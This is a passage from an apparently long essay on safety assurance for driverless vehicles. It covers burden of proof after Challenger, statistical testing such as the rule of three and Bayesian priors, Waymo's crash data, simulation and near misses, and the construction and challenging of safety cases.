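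RAND's argument raises the same issue across time. If early autonomous cars turned out to be more dangerous than human drivers, today's pedestrians would bear the risk for an improvement that later travellers would enjoy. Menon and Alexander note that British nuclear guidance allows a higher short-term risk to achieve a lower one later. They would require the developer to show in the safety case that fewer people will die in the long run, and would use this reasoning only to adjust other ways of balancing risks.

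### Challenger and the burden of proof

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. The forecast was for freezing weather, and they feared that the rubber O-rings in the boosters' joints would seal too slowly in the cold. No shuttle had flown with its rings below 53°F (12°C), and the engineers recommended waiting until the rings were at least that warm.

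NASA managers challenged the evidence, which was mixed. Hot gas had got past the rings on the coldest earlier flight, but rings had also been damaged on a warm one. Thiokol's managers left the call to confer. One of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company withdrew its objection. *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people aboard died.

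Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the presidential commission on the accident that the meeting had reversed the usual roles. Engineers in a flight review normally had to show that a launch was safe, but that night he felt they had to prove beyond doubt that it was unsafe. They could not do this, because nobody had tested the rings in flight at such temperatures. The same lack of evidence would have stopped the launch if NASA had required proof of safety, so the decision depended on which side had to prove its case.

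Better analysis would have helped, because the engineers had focused on flights in which the rings were damaged. When the commission also counted the flights without damage, it found that rings had been damaged in all four launches at ring temperatures of 63°F or colder, but in only three of the twenty warmer launches. Still, a launch decision should not depend on someone spotting this pattern in one evening during the countdown.

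The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in her 1996 history of the decision to launch Challenger, disputed the popular story that reckless managers knowingly broke the rules. NASA's engineers always demanded data from each other, and the managers thought Thiokol was proposing a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch. Over several years, everyone had come to accept some damage to the O-rings as normal. That makes the case more relevant to driverless cars. A company that approved its software last month will tend to treat this month's version as approved too, and an engineer with a new worry will then have to prove it, even if nobody decided to shift the burden of proof to her.

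There are good reasons to place the burden of proof on whoever wants to release the system. The company knows the system best, controls the tests and earns money from the release. The people on the street cannot test it and would suffer the injuries. The UN regulation accordingly puts the burden on manufacturers. The American recall system leaves more of the burden to the regulator, who typically needs a record of problems before acting.

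A rule that doubt counts against release needs some limit. "The software may contain an unknown fault" is true of all software, so accepting it as a reason for delay would block the release of every car. The Thiokol engineers had a much better doubt because they named a part, a condition and a way it could fail, and they had some evidence. A doubt like that should stop a release until somebody answers it with evidence about the same condition. Twenty successful flights in warm weather, for example, don't show that a part will work in freezing weather.

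### When delay also costs lives

*Challenger*'s crew would have been safe on the ground while the engineers argued, but people continue to die in crashes with human drivers while a company runs more tests on driverless cars. If doubt about driverless cars counts against them, the known record of human-driven cars should arguably count too.

It should, and a rough calculation shows how much. Suppose a fleet will run for ten years. If it is sound, it will save 10 lives a year compared with human drivers. If it has a serious flaw, it will cost 30 a year. A further year of testing would reveal the flaw for certain. The expected number of lives saved over the ten years depends on how likely the engineers think it is that the fleet is sound:

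| Chance that the fleet is sound | Release now, never withdraw | Test for a year first | Release now, withdraw after a year if flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80 | 85.5 | 93.5 |
| 70% | −20 | 63 | 61 |

At 95%, testing for a year first leads to more deaths than releasing the cars immediately, provided the company could find the flaw just as well in service and would then withdraw the cars. At 70%, testing first is slightly better, and at 75% the two policies are equal. Releasing the fleet and never withdrawing it is the worst choice in both rows. The strength of the argument from delay therefore depends on how well the company can notice harm and how willing it is to act on it, which is one reason to release a system in stages.

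The calculation leaves out two reasons to require more than 75% confidence. First, the estimate comes from people who want to launch, and Clifford's shipowner would no doubt have put the chance that his ship was sound at 95% or higher. Second, the company's flawed cars would kill people who might otherwise have lived, whereas the company does not cause the deaths that human drivers bring about during the delay. Most people think that the duty not to kill is stronger than the duty to rescue. This distinction matters less for a regulator, which is responsible for the safety of everyone on the road and should count the harm from delay when it decides how much evidence to demand.

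But the harm from delay does not shift the burden of proof. A company that says people are dying because its cars have not been released is claiming that the cars would save them, and it needs the same evidence for this claim as for release. If it has that evidence, it can release the cars. Otherwise, nobody knows whether the delay is causing any deaths.

The case for accepting weaker evidence is better in medicine than for driverless cars. Menon and Alexander point out that a new driverless car usually replaces a human driver, whereas a diagnostic system in a remote region may be used where there is no doctor to replace. Waiting for stronger evidence would then leave patients with no diagnosis. A clinic can also tell each patient what it does not know about the system and ask whether she wants to use it, but a driverless taxi company cannot do the same with every pedestrian.

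## What testing and past operation can prove

The most direct evidence that a driverless car is safe enough would be a long record of driving in which it hurt nobody. The rarer the harm, the longer the record must be. A company can collect enough miles in a few months to learn about minor injuries, but it may need decades to learn about deaths.

### How many clean miles are enough

Suppose a car has the same small chance r of causing some harm in every mile, whatever happened in the miles before. Its chance of completing n miles without harm is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−rn) when r is small. To show that the car's rate is below r, engineers look for a distance that a car with a rate of exactly r would complete cleanly only 5% of the time:

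- e^(−rn) = 0.05
- rn = ln 20, which is about 3
- n is therefore about 3/r

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A car that completes the distance gives its makers 95% confidence that its rate is below r. This means only that a car with a rate of r or higher would have failed the test at least 95% of the time. The chance that this particular car is safe also depends on what else its makers know about it.

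Suppose a company's fleet drives 10 million miles a year, and the company wants to show that its cars kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do. According to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), 1.10 people died per 100 million miles driven in the United States in 2025. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 273 million miles, so the fleet would have to drive for 27 years without a death. The required distance grows as human drivers get safer. At the rate of 0.99 that NHTSA estimated for the first quarter of 2026, it would be 303 million miles.

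Injuries are more common than deaths, so testing for them takes fewer miles. If the limit is one injury crash per million miles, the fleet needs to drive 3 million miles without one, which takes less than four months. But even cars twice as safe as the limit would usually fail this test. They would average 1.5 injury crashes over that distance, so their chance of having none is e^(−1.5), or 22%. Likewise, cars twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of driving the required 273 million miles without a death.

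The company can make the test fairer by allowing a few crashes and driving further:

| Injury crashes allowed | Miles needed for 95% confidence | Chance that a car twice as safe as the limit passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 22% |
| 3 | 7.8 million | 46% |
| 10 | 17.0 million | 77% |

The last version would take the fleet about 20 months. The company has to choose the distance and the number of crashes allowed before it starts. If it keeps driving until the figures happen to look good, a dangerous car has more than a 5% chance of passing.

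### Constant risk and unchanged software

The rule of three applies one failure rate to every mile, although a mile along an empty avenue at noon is much safer than a mile past a school at closing time. This does no harm if the test contains the same mixture of miles as the cars will drive later, but often it does not. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, warn against using summer driving to predict how a car will behave in winter, and point out that a single test car cannot sample every region where a fleet will operate. *CUBICS* (2026) proposes estimating a separate probability of failure for each kind of situation. This prevents good results on easy miles from masking poor results on hard ones, but each situation then needs its own evidence, and engineers will have the least evidence for the rarest situations.

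The rule also applies to a single, unchanging system. Over 27 years a company would replace its software many times, and on a strict reading the count of miles would restart with each new version. Adding the miles of all the versions together means assuming that no update made the car worse. The company could avoid this by freezing the software until the test was over, but it would then leave known faults unfixed in cars on the road.

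A further assumption is that each mile is an independent trial. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) compares calculations with and without this assumption. When independence is assumed, confidence approaches certainty as clean tests accumulate, but without that assumption, more clean tests can eventually *lower* the confidence an assessor is entitled to. This can happen because a very long clean record is also what one would expect if the tests kept repeating the same easy cases.

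### Earlier results from software engineering

Engineers faced this problem with aircraft long before cars. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a flight system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would fail on average once every ten billion hours, or more than a million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take about 114 years on average to produce one failure.

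Butler and Finelli also checked whether repairing bugs as they appeared would be quicker. They fitted a trend to the failure rates of six experimental programs and extended it to the rate required for aircraft. To reach that rate, engineers would have had to remove 23 bugs from one program, and finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explained why repairs bring diminishing returns. The bugs that cause frequent failures show up early, and the remaining bugs each cause failures very rarely.

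They went on to ask what a person who knew nothing else about a program could conclude from a period without failures. Suppose that before the test she considers every failure rate λ equally likely. After a clean period of length t₀, the high rates look much less likely than the low ones, and her belief in each rate is in proportion to e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving a further period t over all these rates gives a simple formula:

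chance of a further clean period t = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If the future period is as long as the failure-free period already observed, the chance of no failure is one half. A fleet that has driven 10 million miles without an injury would have an even chance of driving another 10 million without one, and a one in ten chance of driving another 90 million. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that anyone who wants to be sure of a billion failure-free hours after much less testing must already have strong beliefs about the system's reliability, and good scientific reasons for them.

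In 2016, Kalra and Paddock at RAND calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they are as safe as human drivers. They used a human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, which is almost the same as the rate for 2025. Strigini translates this distance into 100 cars driving nonstop at 25 miles an hour for 12.5 years. Showing a 20% improvement on human drivers, with some deaths along the way, would take about 5 billion miles, or about 230 years for the same 100 cars.

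### Adding what the makers already know

Before a company tests a car on the road, its engineers have reviewed the design, tested the parts and driven on closed tracks. Bayesian statistics lets them include this knowledge as a prior, which is how likely they thought each possible failure rate was before the road test.

A full prior assigns a probability to every possible rate, which is far more than engineers can claim to know. If they fill in the rest with a convenient curve, the answer may depend on that curve. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor instead states only the beliefs she can defend, and the calculation uses whichever prior fits those beliefs and gives the least favourable answer.

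Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, work through an example in which the makers are 90% confident, before the road test, that their cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers. They want to be 95% confident that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. The calculation is easiest to follow as a matter of odds:

1. The odds that the cars are very safe start at 90 to 10, or 9 to 1.
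2. They have to reach 95 to 5, or 19 to 1, so the road test must multiply them by 19/9, which is about 2.1.
3. The calculation places the other 10% at a death rate just above the human one, because such cars are the hardest to distinguish from acceptable ones.
4. The very safe cars would complete 69 million miles without a death about 99% of the time, and the slightly too dangerous ones about 47% of the time. Dividing 99 by 47 gives the required 2.1.

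So 69 million miles are enough, and our fleet could drive them in seven years instead of 27. If the makers start with only 10% confidence, the odds begin at 1 to 9 and the test has to multiply them by 171. That takes 476 million miles, so a sceptic who uses this method needs more evidence than the rule of three requires.

The same method applies to software updates. Suppose the company replaces the first version after it has completed its 69 million miles. If the engineers are certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. If they are 99% sure, it needs about 19 million clean miles. If they are 80% sure, it needs 170 million, more than twice as many as the first version, because the strong prior applied to the first version and the engineers know only that the second is probably at least as good.

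Choosing a conservative prior is also difficult. Zhao and colleagues show that the least favourable prior depends on what one wants to calculate. The prior that is most cautious about whether the cars are within a limit is not the most cautious about how many deaths to expect, so an engineer who reuses it to estimate deaths will err towards optimism.

### Bootstrapping from a small fleet

Bishop and colleagues estimate how likely a company's cars are to get through another year without a mishap. The company needs to know this to decide whether to run them for that year, but it doesn't need to know their death rate for all time. Bishop and colleagues describe a process they call bootstrapping, in which the company starts with a few cars, uses their clean record to justify running more, and then uses the longer record to justify adding more again.

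Suppose the engineers are 90% confident that the system has no fault that could cause a serious accident, and the fleet then drives its first 10 million miles without one. The fleet now has at least a 95% chance of driving the next 30 million miles without a serious accident. Someone with no prior knowledge, using Littlewood and Strigini's formula, would put that chance at 25% from the same record.

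The result depends on how long a fault could stay hidden. A fault that often caused accidents would probably have caused one in the first 10 million miles, and a fault that very rarely caused them would probably stay hidden for the next 30 million too. The fault that lowers the chance of a clean 30 million miles the most is between these, at about one accident every 21 million miles. It would stay hidden through the first 10 million miles about 62% of the time, and through all 40 million about 15% of the time. If this is the possible fault, the chance that the next 30 million miles are clean is (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.15) ÷ (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.62), or about 95%.

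This argument fails after a single accident. Bishop and colleagues accept this limitation because an acceptably safe car should not have a serious accident early on. They doubt that anyone could be 90% confident that an ordinary driverless car has no dangerous fault, though they think such confidence is plausible for simple machines in controlled places, such as a truck in an open mine. For cars on public roads, they replace "no fault" with "a very low accident rate", which gives nearly the same answer for a small test fleet but stops working as the mileage grows.

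### Where the prior comes from

One objection is that most of the engineers' confidence comes from the 90% prior, and Bishop and colleagues' figures support this. To be 95% confident about as much driving as the fleet has already done, the engineers need a prior of 82%. For a hundred times as much driving, they need a prior of 95%, so the road test adds almost nothing to their confidence.

Engineers have been badly wrong about such figures. Bishop and colleagues mention the early Space Shuttle software, which had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first Ariane 5 control system, which was certain to destroy the rocket. Both systems came from expensive, extensively checked projects.

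A company might appeal to its track record instead. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that had succeeded in all n of its previous uses. If nothing else is known about the method, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). To reach 90%, a company would need eight earlier products that were similar to the new one and known to be extremely safe, and probably no maker of driverless cars could point to even two.

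Another possible source is a safety monitor, a separate, simpler system that brakes when the car gets too close to something. Engineers can check a simple system more thoroughly than a neural network. But some dangers in traffic are hard to detect or escape, and how much a monitor helps depends on the kinds of mistakes the car makes. The engineers therefore have to test the monitor and the car together, which returns them to the original problem. They also must not use the same miles both to support the 90% and as part of the road test.

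I would not conclude that the method is useless, though.

A regulator can repeat the calculation with its own prior. If the required distance then rises from 69 million miles to 476 million, both sides know they disagree about the evidence from before the road test, and can review that evidence in the safety case.

### Waymo's first 271 million driverless miles

By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its published rates and reductions imply roughly these totals:

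| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An airbag opening in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| An injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84% to 97% |

The intervals treat the human figures as exact, so they cover only the chance variation in Waymo's own small numbers. Chance still cannot plausibly explain differences this large. With a benchmark of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, by the rule of three, about 14 million miles without a serious crash would be enough to show a lower rate, and Waymo has driven nearly twenty times that distance.

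The improvement varies with the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. The reduction was much smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 instead of 169, and these now make up about half of the cars' injury crashes.

Waymo's crash rate is hard to compare with that of human drivers because Waymo must report even minor contact to NHTSA, while many human drivers never report their crashes. Waymo therefore raises the human injury-crash figure to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes not reported to police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries, which probably understates its reduction in those crashes.

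The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars. Waymo says that nobody has the mileage data to calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, so its figures help compare its cars with the average driver but are much weaker evidence of whether they meet Britain's standard of a careful and competent driver. The age of the human-driven cars made little difference in a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles that the reinsurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent models.

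Most of this analysis comes from Waymo or its partners, although Waymo publishes the data so others can repeat the analysis. *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a study from October 2026, offers a partial check.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) uses reports from every company required to file them to compare the mix of crash types with that of human drivers. It cannot show how often the cars crash, because it does not use mileage, but its results agree with Waymo's finding that intersection and single-vehicle crashes fell the most. Quartz (2026) reports that outside analysts are concerned that the cars drive only on city roads Waymo has mapped in advance. The comparison also leaves out freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow.

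Waymo pools the miles driven by all its software versions because dividing them would leave too few to assess each one. The pooled record is therefore strong evidence about the fleet's safety so far and about how Waymo decides what to release. It is weaker evidence about the next version, and Waymo uses a separate safety case to approve each release.

The record also cannot show much about deaths. Waymo groups them with serious injuries and does not compare them separately, because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. At the national rate for 2025, 271.3 million miles of human driving would involve about three deaths. Even with no deaths, the record would fall just short of the 273 million miles without a death that the rule of three requires. With one death, the result would be inconclusive, since cars no safer than average would have one death or none about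 20% of the time. The national rate is also a crude benchmark for city streets, because it includes freeways and country roads.

The 95% reduction in serious injuries suggests that there would be fewer deaths too, since most measures that prevent serious injuries should also prevent some deaths, and a reduction that large leaves a wide margin for error. But this inference depends on the remaining crashes being about as deadly as those of human drivers. A rare fault that made a car drive into people at full speed would add few crashes to the total but account for a large share of the deaths.

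### What simulated miles can add

Simulation lets engineers test rare situations directly. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van once in every 100,000 miles. A fleet would encounter this ten times in a million miles, but engineers can simulate it a million times. If the simulated car hits the child in 20 of those runs, they can estimate the real collision rate by multiplying ten encounters per million miles by 20 in a million. The result is one collision every 5 billion miles, a rate too low for a road test to measure.

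That estimate depends on the accuracy of its inputs. If children run out five times as often as the engineers think, and the real car fails to detect them ten times as often as the simulated one because its cameras work poorly in low sun, the true rate is fifty times higher, or one collision every 100 million miles. Another million runs would make the figure of 20 more precise but would not correct either error.

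Engineers need to show three things before simulated miles count as evidence about the road. Simulated situations must count in proportion to how often they occur in traffic. The simulated sensors and road users must behave like real ones, which engineers can check by using the simulator to predict the results of track tests and road drives that they did not use to build it. The simulator must also be able to reproduce the failures that matter. Volvo assumed perfect sensors in its simulations of the Tempe crash, so no number of runs could have revealed a sensor failure.

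Waymo has used simulation to make up for the shortage of data on deaths. It reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence that the cars would avoid the mistakes that kill people now. But reconstructions of human crashes cannot reveal mistakes that only a machine would make. In the Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg, for example, the software discarded her previous positions each time it changed its classification of her.

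Faster testing works better for some other systems. Butler and Finelli calculated that engineers could establish extreme reliability in a reasonable time if a system rarely had to make a decision and each test was quick. Software that reads X-rays comes closer to this than a car does, because a hospital can run a year's worth of stored images through it overnight, if someone has established the right diagnosis for each.

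### When near misses can stand in for crashes

Near misses happen much more often than crashes, so a company can measure their rate across its fleet in weeks. Suppose its cars have one near miss every 10,000 miles, and one near miss in a thousand would have ended in an injury. The company could then estimate a rate of one injury crash every 10 million miles, long before one happened.

The weak point is the one-in-a-thousand figure, which may not apply to machines if it comes from human drivers. A person who notices a pedestrian late will usually brake hard and leave a near miss in the record. A car that never recognises the pedestrian does not brake. If the pedestrian happens to step back in time, the car's log may contain nothing unusual, so the most dangerous failures could be missing from the data.

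Companies have used takeovers by human test drivers in a similar way. Zhao and colleagues consider the trend in takeovers useful for planning tests but not for supporting claims about safety. Takeovers might fall because the software has improved, but drivers also intervene less when they trust it more.

Operating records can also mislead when they count failures without recording their type. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe a monitor that can either let the car carry out its plan or intervene. In their example, it makes 50,000 decisions, intervenes needlessly twice and misses a real danger twice. If the log recorded only the total of four failures, nobody could tell from it how many were needless interventions and how many were missed dangers. They prove that an assessor who tries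 to use such a log cautiously may still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

If the monitor brakes and no collision follows, engineers cannot tell even from a detailed log whether the braking was necessary. They have to simulate what the car and everyone around it would otherwise have done, so weaknesses in the simulator also affect the count of near misses.

A company that wants to use near misses as evidence of safety should define them before it collects the data. It should also look for cases that the car did not detect, for example by having people review a random sample of recordings. It should then show that the measure has predicted crashes of the same type in earlier versions or other fleets. Few companies have had enough crashes to show this for serious injuries, let alone deaths. A company can still act on bad news without knowing the exact ratio of near misses to crashes.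 If its cars begin to pass much closer to cyclists after an update, that is reason enough to investigate. A drop in near misses, however, justifies more confidence only once there is evidence that crashes fall too.

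## Building a safety case and looking for its weaknesses

By the time a company wants to release a driverless vehicle, it has evidence from test drives, simulations, design reviews and perhaps counts of near misses. Each piece of evidence helps settle only part of whether the vehicle is safe enough to release, and the pieces may conflict. In a safety case, the engineers set out what each piece is supposed to establish and how these smaller conclusions fit together.

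Engineers usually draw the argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top, narrower claims below it and the evidence at the bottom. Porter and colleagues use the Goal Structuring Notation, a common way of drawing such trees. Researchers at the University of York developed it in the 1990s, building on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of informal argument. Britain's offshore oil industry had to adopt safety cases after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988.

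### A shuttle that has to see people at night

Suppose a company wants to run a driverless shuttle between a railway station and a hospital. One branch of its safety case might look like this:

| Part of the argument | For the shuttle |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The shuttle is acceptably safe to run without a driver between the station and the hospital |
| Operating domain | One two-kilometre route, at up to 15 miles an hour, by day and night, with the street lights on and no fog or snow |
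| Hazard | At night, the shuttle fails to recognise a person in its path and drives on |
| Requirement | In at least 999 of 1,000 night-time encounters, the camera software recognises the person, in the right place, before the shuttle is within 25 metres |
| Training data | 200,000 night images from the route, with every person labelled |
| Test result | 3,000 night-time encounters that the engineers did not use for training, with nobody missed |
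| Assumption | A separate laser scanner will usually stop the shuttle if the camera software misses someone |
| Remaining doubt | Hardly anyone in the data is sitting or lying on the road |

The 25 metres are the shuttle's stopping distance plus a safety margin. At 15 miles an hour, the shuttle covers 6.7 metres a second. If it takes half a second to react and then brakes gently enough to keep standing passengers on their feet, it needs about 11 metres to stop. The other 14 metres or so allow for wet roads and worn tyres.

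The requirement is based on encounters with people, although video frames would be easier to count, because the software's misses are related. If it overlooks a woman in a dark coat in one frame, it will probably overlook her in the next. At ten frames a second, the camera takes about 20 frames between the 25-metre mark and the last point at which the shuttle can stop. Software that finds people in 93% of frames would almost never miss someone in all 20 if the misses were unrelated, so the 93% figure can make it seem more reliable than it is.

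By the rule of three, 3,000 encounters without a miss give 95% confidence that the software misses fewer than one person in 1,000. If the shuttle meets 20 people in its path every night, software that misses one in 1,000 would miss about seven a year, which is too many, so the branch also depends on the laser scanner. If the scanner fails in one in 1,000 of the cases in which the camera software has missed someone, both will miss the same person about once in 140 years. If rain and dark clothing impair both sensors, and the scanner fails in one in ten of those cases, this will happen about every 16 months. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) advises developers not to assume that different components fail independently, and to use experimental data on joint failures where they can.

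The branch combines a piece of physics, a statistical test, a set of labelled pictures and an assumption about a scanner. The tree shows that the test, which is the strongest of these, does not support the assumption about the scanner, which is the weakest.

### AMLAS, SACE and UL 4600

The company can use an existing structure for its argument. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) explains how to build the part of a safety case that concerns a single machine-learning component, such as the shuttle's camera software. The method's six stages cover the component's role in the system, its safety requirements, its data, its training, its verification and its installation in the finished machine. Each stage ends with a piece of argument, for which the guidance includes a template.

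Much of the work under AMLAS is translating ordinary safety requirements into something engineers can measure. In one of the method's examples, a car must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing from 50 metres away. The model must therefore draw a box around each pedestrian that is at most 10% larger than the smallest box that would contain the whole person. The data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For the shuttle, this means pictures taken from the height of its own camera, in every kind of light on the route, with correct labels and enough people of every kind. As a medical example of data that falls short, the guidance cites DeepMind's model for detecting acute kidney failure, which was trained on data in which 93.6% of the patients were male.

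*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) gives a worked example of a safety case for a pedestrian emergency-braking component. It follows AMLAS, which calls for 34 pieces of evidence.

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), also from York, deals with the whole machine. It divides the top claim in two. The company must show that the shuttle is safe within its operating domain and that it remains safe outside it. For example, the company needs evidence that if fog comes down halfway to the hospital, the shuttle will recognise that it is leaving its domain and respond sensibly, such as by pulling in at the next stop. SACE leaves learned components to AMLAS and covers only the work before release. It also assumes that somebody has already defined "sufficiently safe".

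The American standard UL 4600 sets out how to judge a safety case, but companies decide how to produce one. The third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), covers a vehicle's whole life and the infrastructure and services its safety depends on. It requires some specific items, such as a hazard log, but does not prescribe a design process. It has no pass mark for safety, and UL describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient.

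The shuttle company could use AMLAS to build the part of the safety case about its camera software, SACE to build the whole case, and UL 4600 to check the case for missing topics. The company would still have to find out elsewhere how many injuries are acceptable.

The American industry has taken up safety cases partly by choice. Uber's self-driving division published a framework for its own safety case in July 2019, sixteen months after the Tempe crash, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. UL Standards & Engagement, the body behind UL 4600, describes a bill in Congress that would require makers of driverless trucks to show, through a safety case, that their trucks are at least as safe as conventional ones.

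### Three attacks on the branch

A defeater is a reason that, if true, would undermine a claim or the step that supports it. The shuttle branch has at least three defeaters.

The 3,000 test encounters include nobody in a wheelchair, although the route ends at a hospital. Suppose 2% of the people the shuttle meets use wheelchairs and the software misses a fifth of them. Then for every 1,000 people it meets, it misses four wheelchair users, which is four times the limit, and the test could not have revealed this. The company could include wheelchair users in proportion to their numbers, in 60 of the 3,000 encounters. That would expose software that misses a fifth of them, but software that misses one in a hundred would still have a 55% chance of passing all 60. To show that wheelchair users have the same protection as everyone else, the company would need 3,000 encounters with wheelchair users.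 Until then, it could keep an attendant on board at night.

Next, somebody discovers that the company changed its labelling rules halfway through the project. The labellers first marked the centre of each person, then switched to the point closest to the roadway, as in one of AMLAS's examples. For a man pushing a bicycle, these points may be a metre apart. The software has learned from a mixture of the two, and if the test pictures carry the old labels, the test counts the software as right when it places the man a metre too far from the shuttle's path. The engineers can fix this by relabelling the old pictures, retraining the software and repeating the test. Labelling rules can matter a good deal, as in a study cited by Hawkins and colleagues, where a model made 30% fewer errors after three eye specialists began settling disputed labels by adjudication instead of a majority vote.

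Then the supplier stops making the camera, and the company fits a newer one. The new camera takes sharper pictures but processes dim light differently, and all the test results come from the shuttle with the old camera. Those results still give some reason for optimism, but to rely on them, the engineers must show that the difference between the cameras does not matter. For example, they could mount both on one shuttle and compare what the software recognises at night.

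Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, would call all three undercutting defeaters. They break the link between the evidence and the claim, but the software may still be good. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a safety driver having to brake for a man whom the camera software and the scanner both missed. In that case more paperwork will not help, and the company may have to change the shuttle.

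Teams often keep poor records of such attacks. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, reviewed 46 papers and found that engineers describe defeaters inconsistently and often don't record why they dismissed one, which makes it possible to game an audit and project false confidence. They propose a card for each defeater that records who raised it, which part of the system it affects, how the team answered it, what risk remains, and what should prompt the team to revisit it. If "repeat if the camera changes" had been written on a card for the night test, the purchasing department might have known to ask the safety team before ordering a new model. Gohar and colleagues have tried the cards on only two case studies. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) lists defeaters drawn from published safety cases, though nobody had tested the list with users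 when the paper appeared.

### Assurance 2.0 and the demand for indefeasibility

Robin Bloomfield (City, University of London, and the safety consultancy Adelard) and John Rushby (the research institute SRI International) take their standard of justified belief, indefeasibility, from philosophy. A belief is indefeasible if the people who hold it have dealt with every doubt they have identified, and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. This does not require certainty. The shuttle company may still have some doubts, provided that it has examined them and consciously decided to accept them.

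One of the methods they recommend is to make each step of the argument deductive wherever possible, so that the claim has to be true if everything beneath it is true. "We have dealt with hazards A, B and C, so the shuttle is safe" is not deductive, because there may be a hazard D. The team has to add the claim that A, B and C are the only hazards that matter, and then find evidence for it. Until it does, the unsupported claim stays visible in the diagram.

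Another is to ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. Let p be the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and q the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. One measure of the weight of the evidence, named after John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim, is

weight = (p − q) / (p + q)

Suppose good camera software misses one person in 10,000 and bad software misses one in 1,000. Good software would get through 3,000 encounters without a miss about 74% of the time, and bad software about 5% of the time. The weight of a clean result is then (0.74 − 0.05) / (0.74 + 0.05), or about 0.87, where 1 is the maximum. The same result has zero weight as evidence that the software recognises people in wheelchairs, because the test contained none and a clean result was equally likely whether that claim is true or false. In most cases Bloomfield and Rushby would not calculate the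 figure, because they think estimates such as "high" and "low" are enough to expose evidence of this kind.

They also suggest that a separate team could write a countercase, an argument that the shuttle is unsafe. This team has the easier job, because it needs only one strong defeater.

One objection to this standard is that it depends on what the team finds credible. Bloomfield and Rushby say that a case stops being indefeasible when there may be doubts that nobody has thought of. But there may always be such doubts, and an unimaginative team will list fewer doubts than an imaginative one. In practice, a company can show that it has searched hard, and an assessor has to judge whether the search was good enough. Deductive steps move this difficulty into the claim that the list of hazards is complete, which is usually the hardest claim in the tree to support. This is still an improvement,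 because a reviewer then knows which claim to challenge.

It is also unclear what a team gains by answering a defeater. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) explain in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* that some writers think the argument only returns to where it was before anyone raised the doubt, while others think it becomes stronger. The wheelchair example supports the second view, since the company would know more about its software after a proper test. But if companies get credit for each defeater they answer, they have an incentive to fill the list with easy ones. Some practitioners Diemert and colleagues interviewed pointed out that engineers can often reword an ordinary claim as a defeater, making a case look more thoroughly tested than it is.

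### Putting a number on the whole argument

The 95% figure for the shuttle's night test rests on a statistical method and some stated assumptions. One might try to calculate a similar figure for the whole safety case. If the top claim depends on several independent claims that must all be true, this would mean multiplying the confidence in each.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried this on a small, seven-part fragment of a safety case for an AI model. To be 95% confident in the whole fragment, they needed to be 99.3% confident in every part. With 98% confidence in each part, confidence in the whole falls to 87%, and few people can tell whether they are 98% or 99.3% sure that a list of hazards is complete. If the parts are not independent, one can add up the doubts instead, which may overstate the total doubt but won't understate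 it. Seven doubts of 0.7% add up to 4.9%, so each part still needs about 99.3% confidence.

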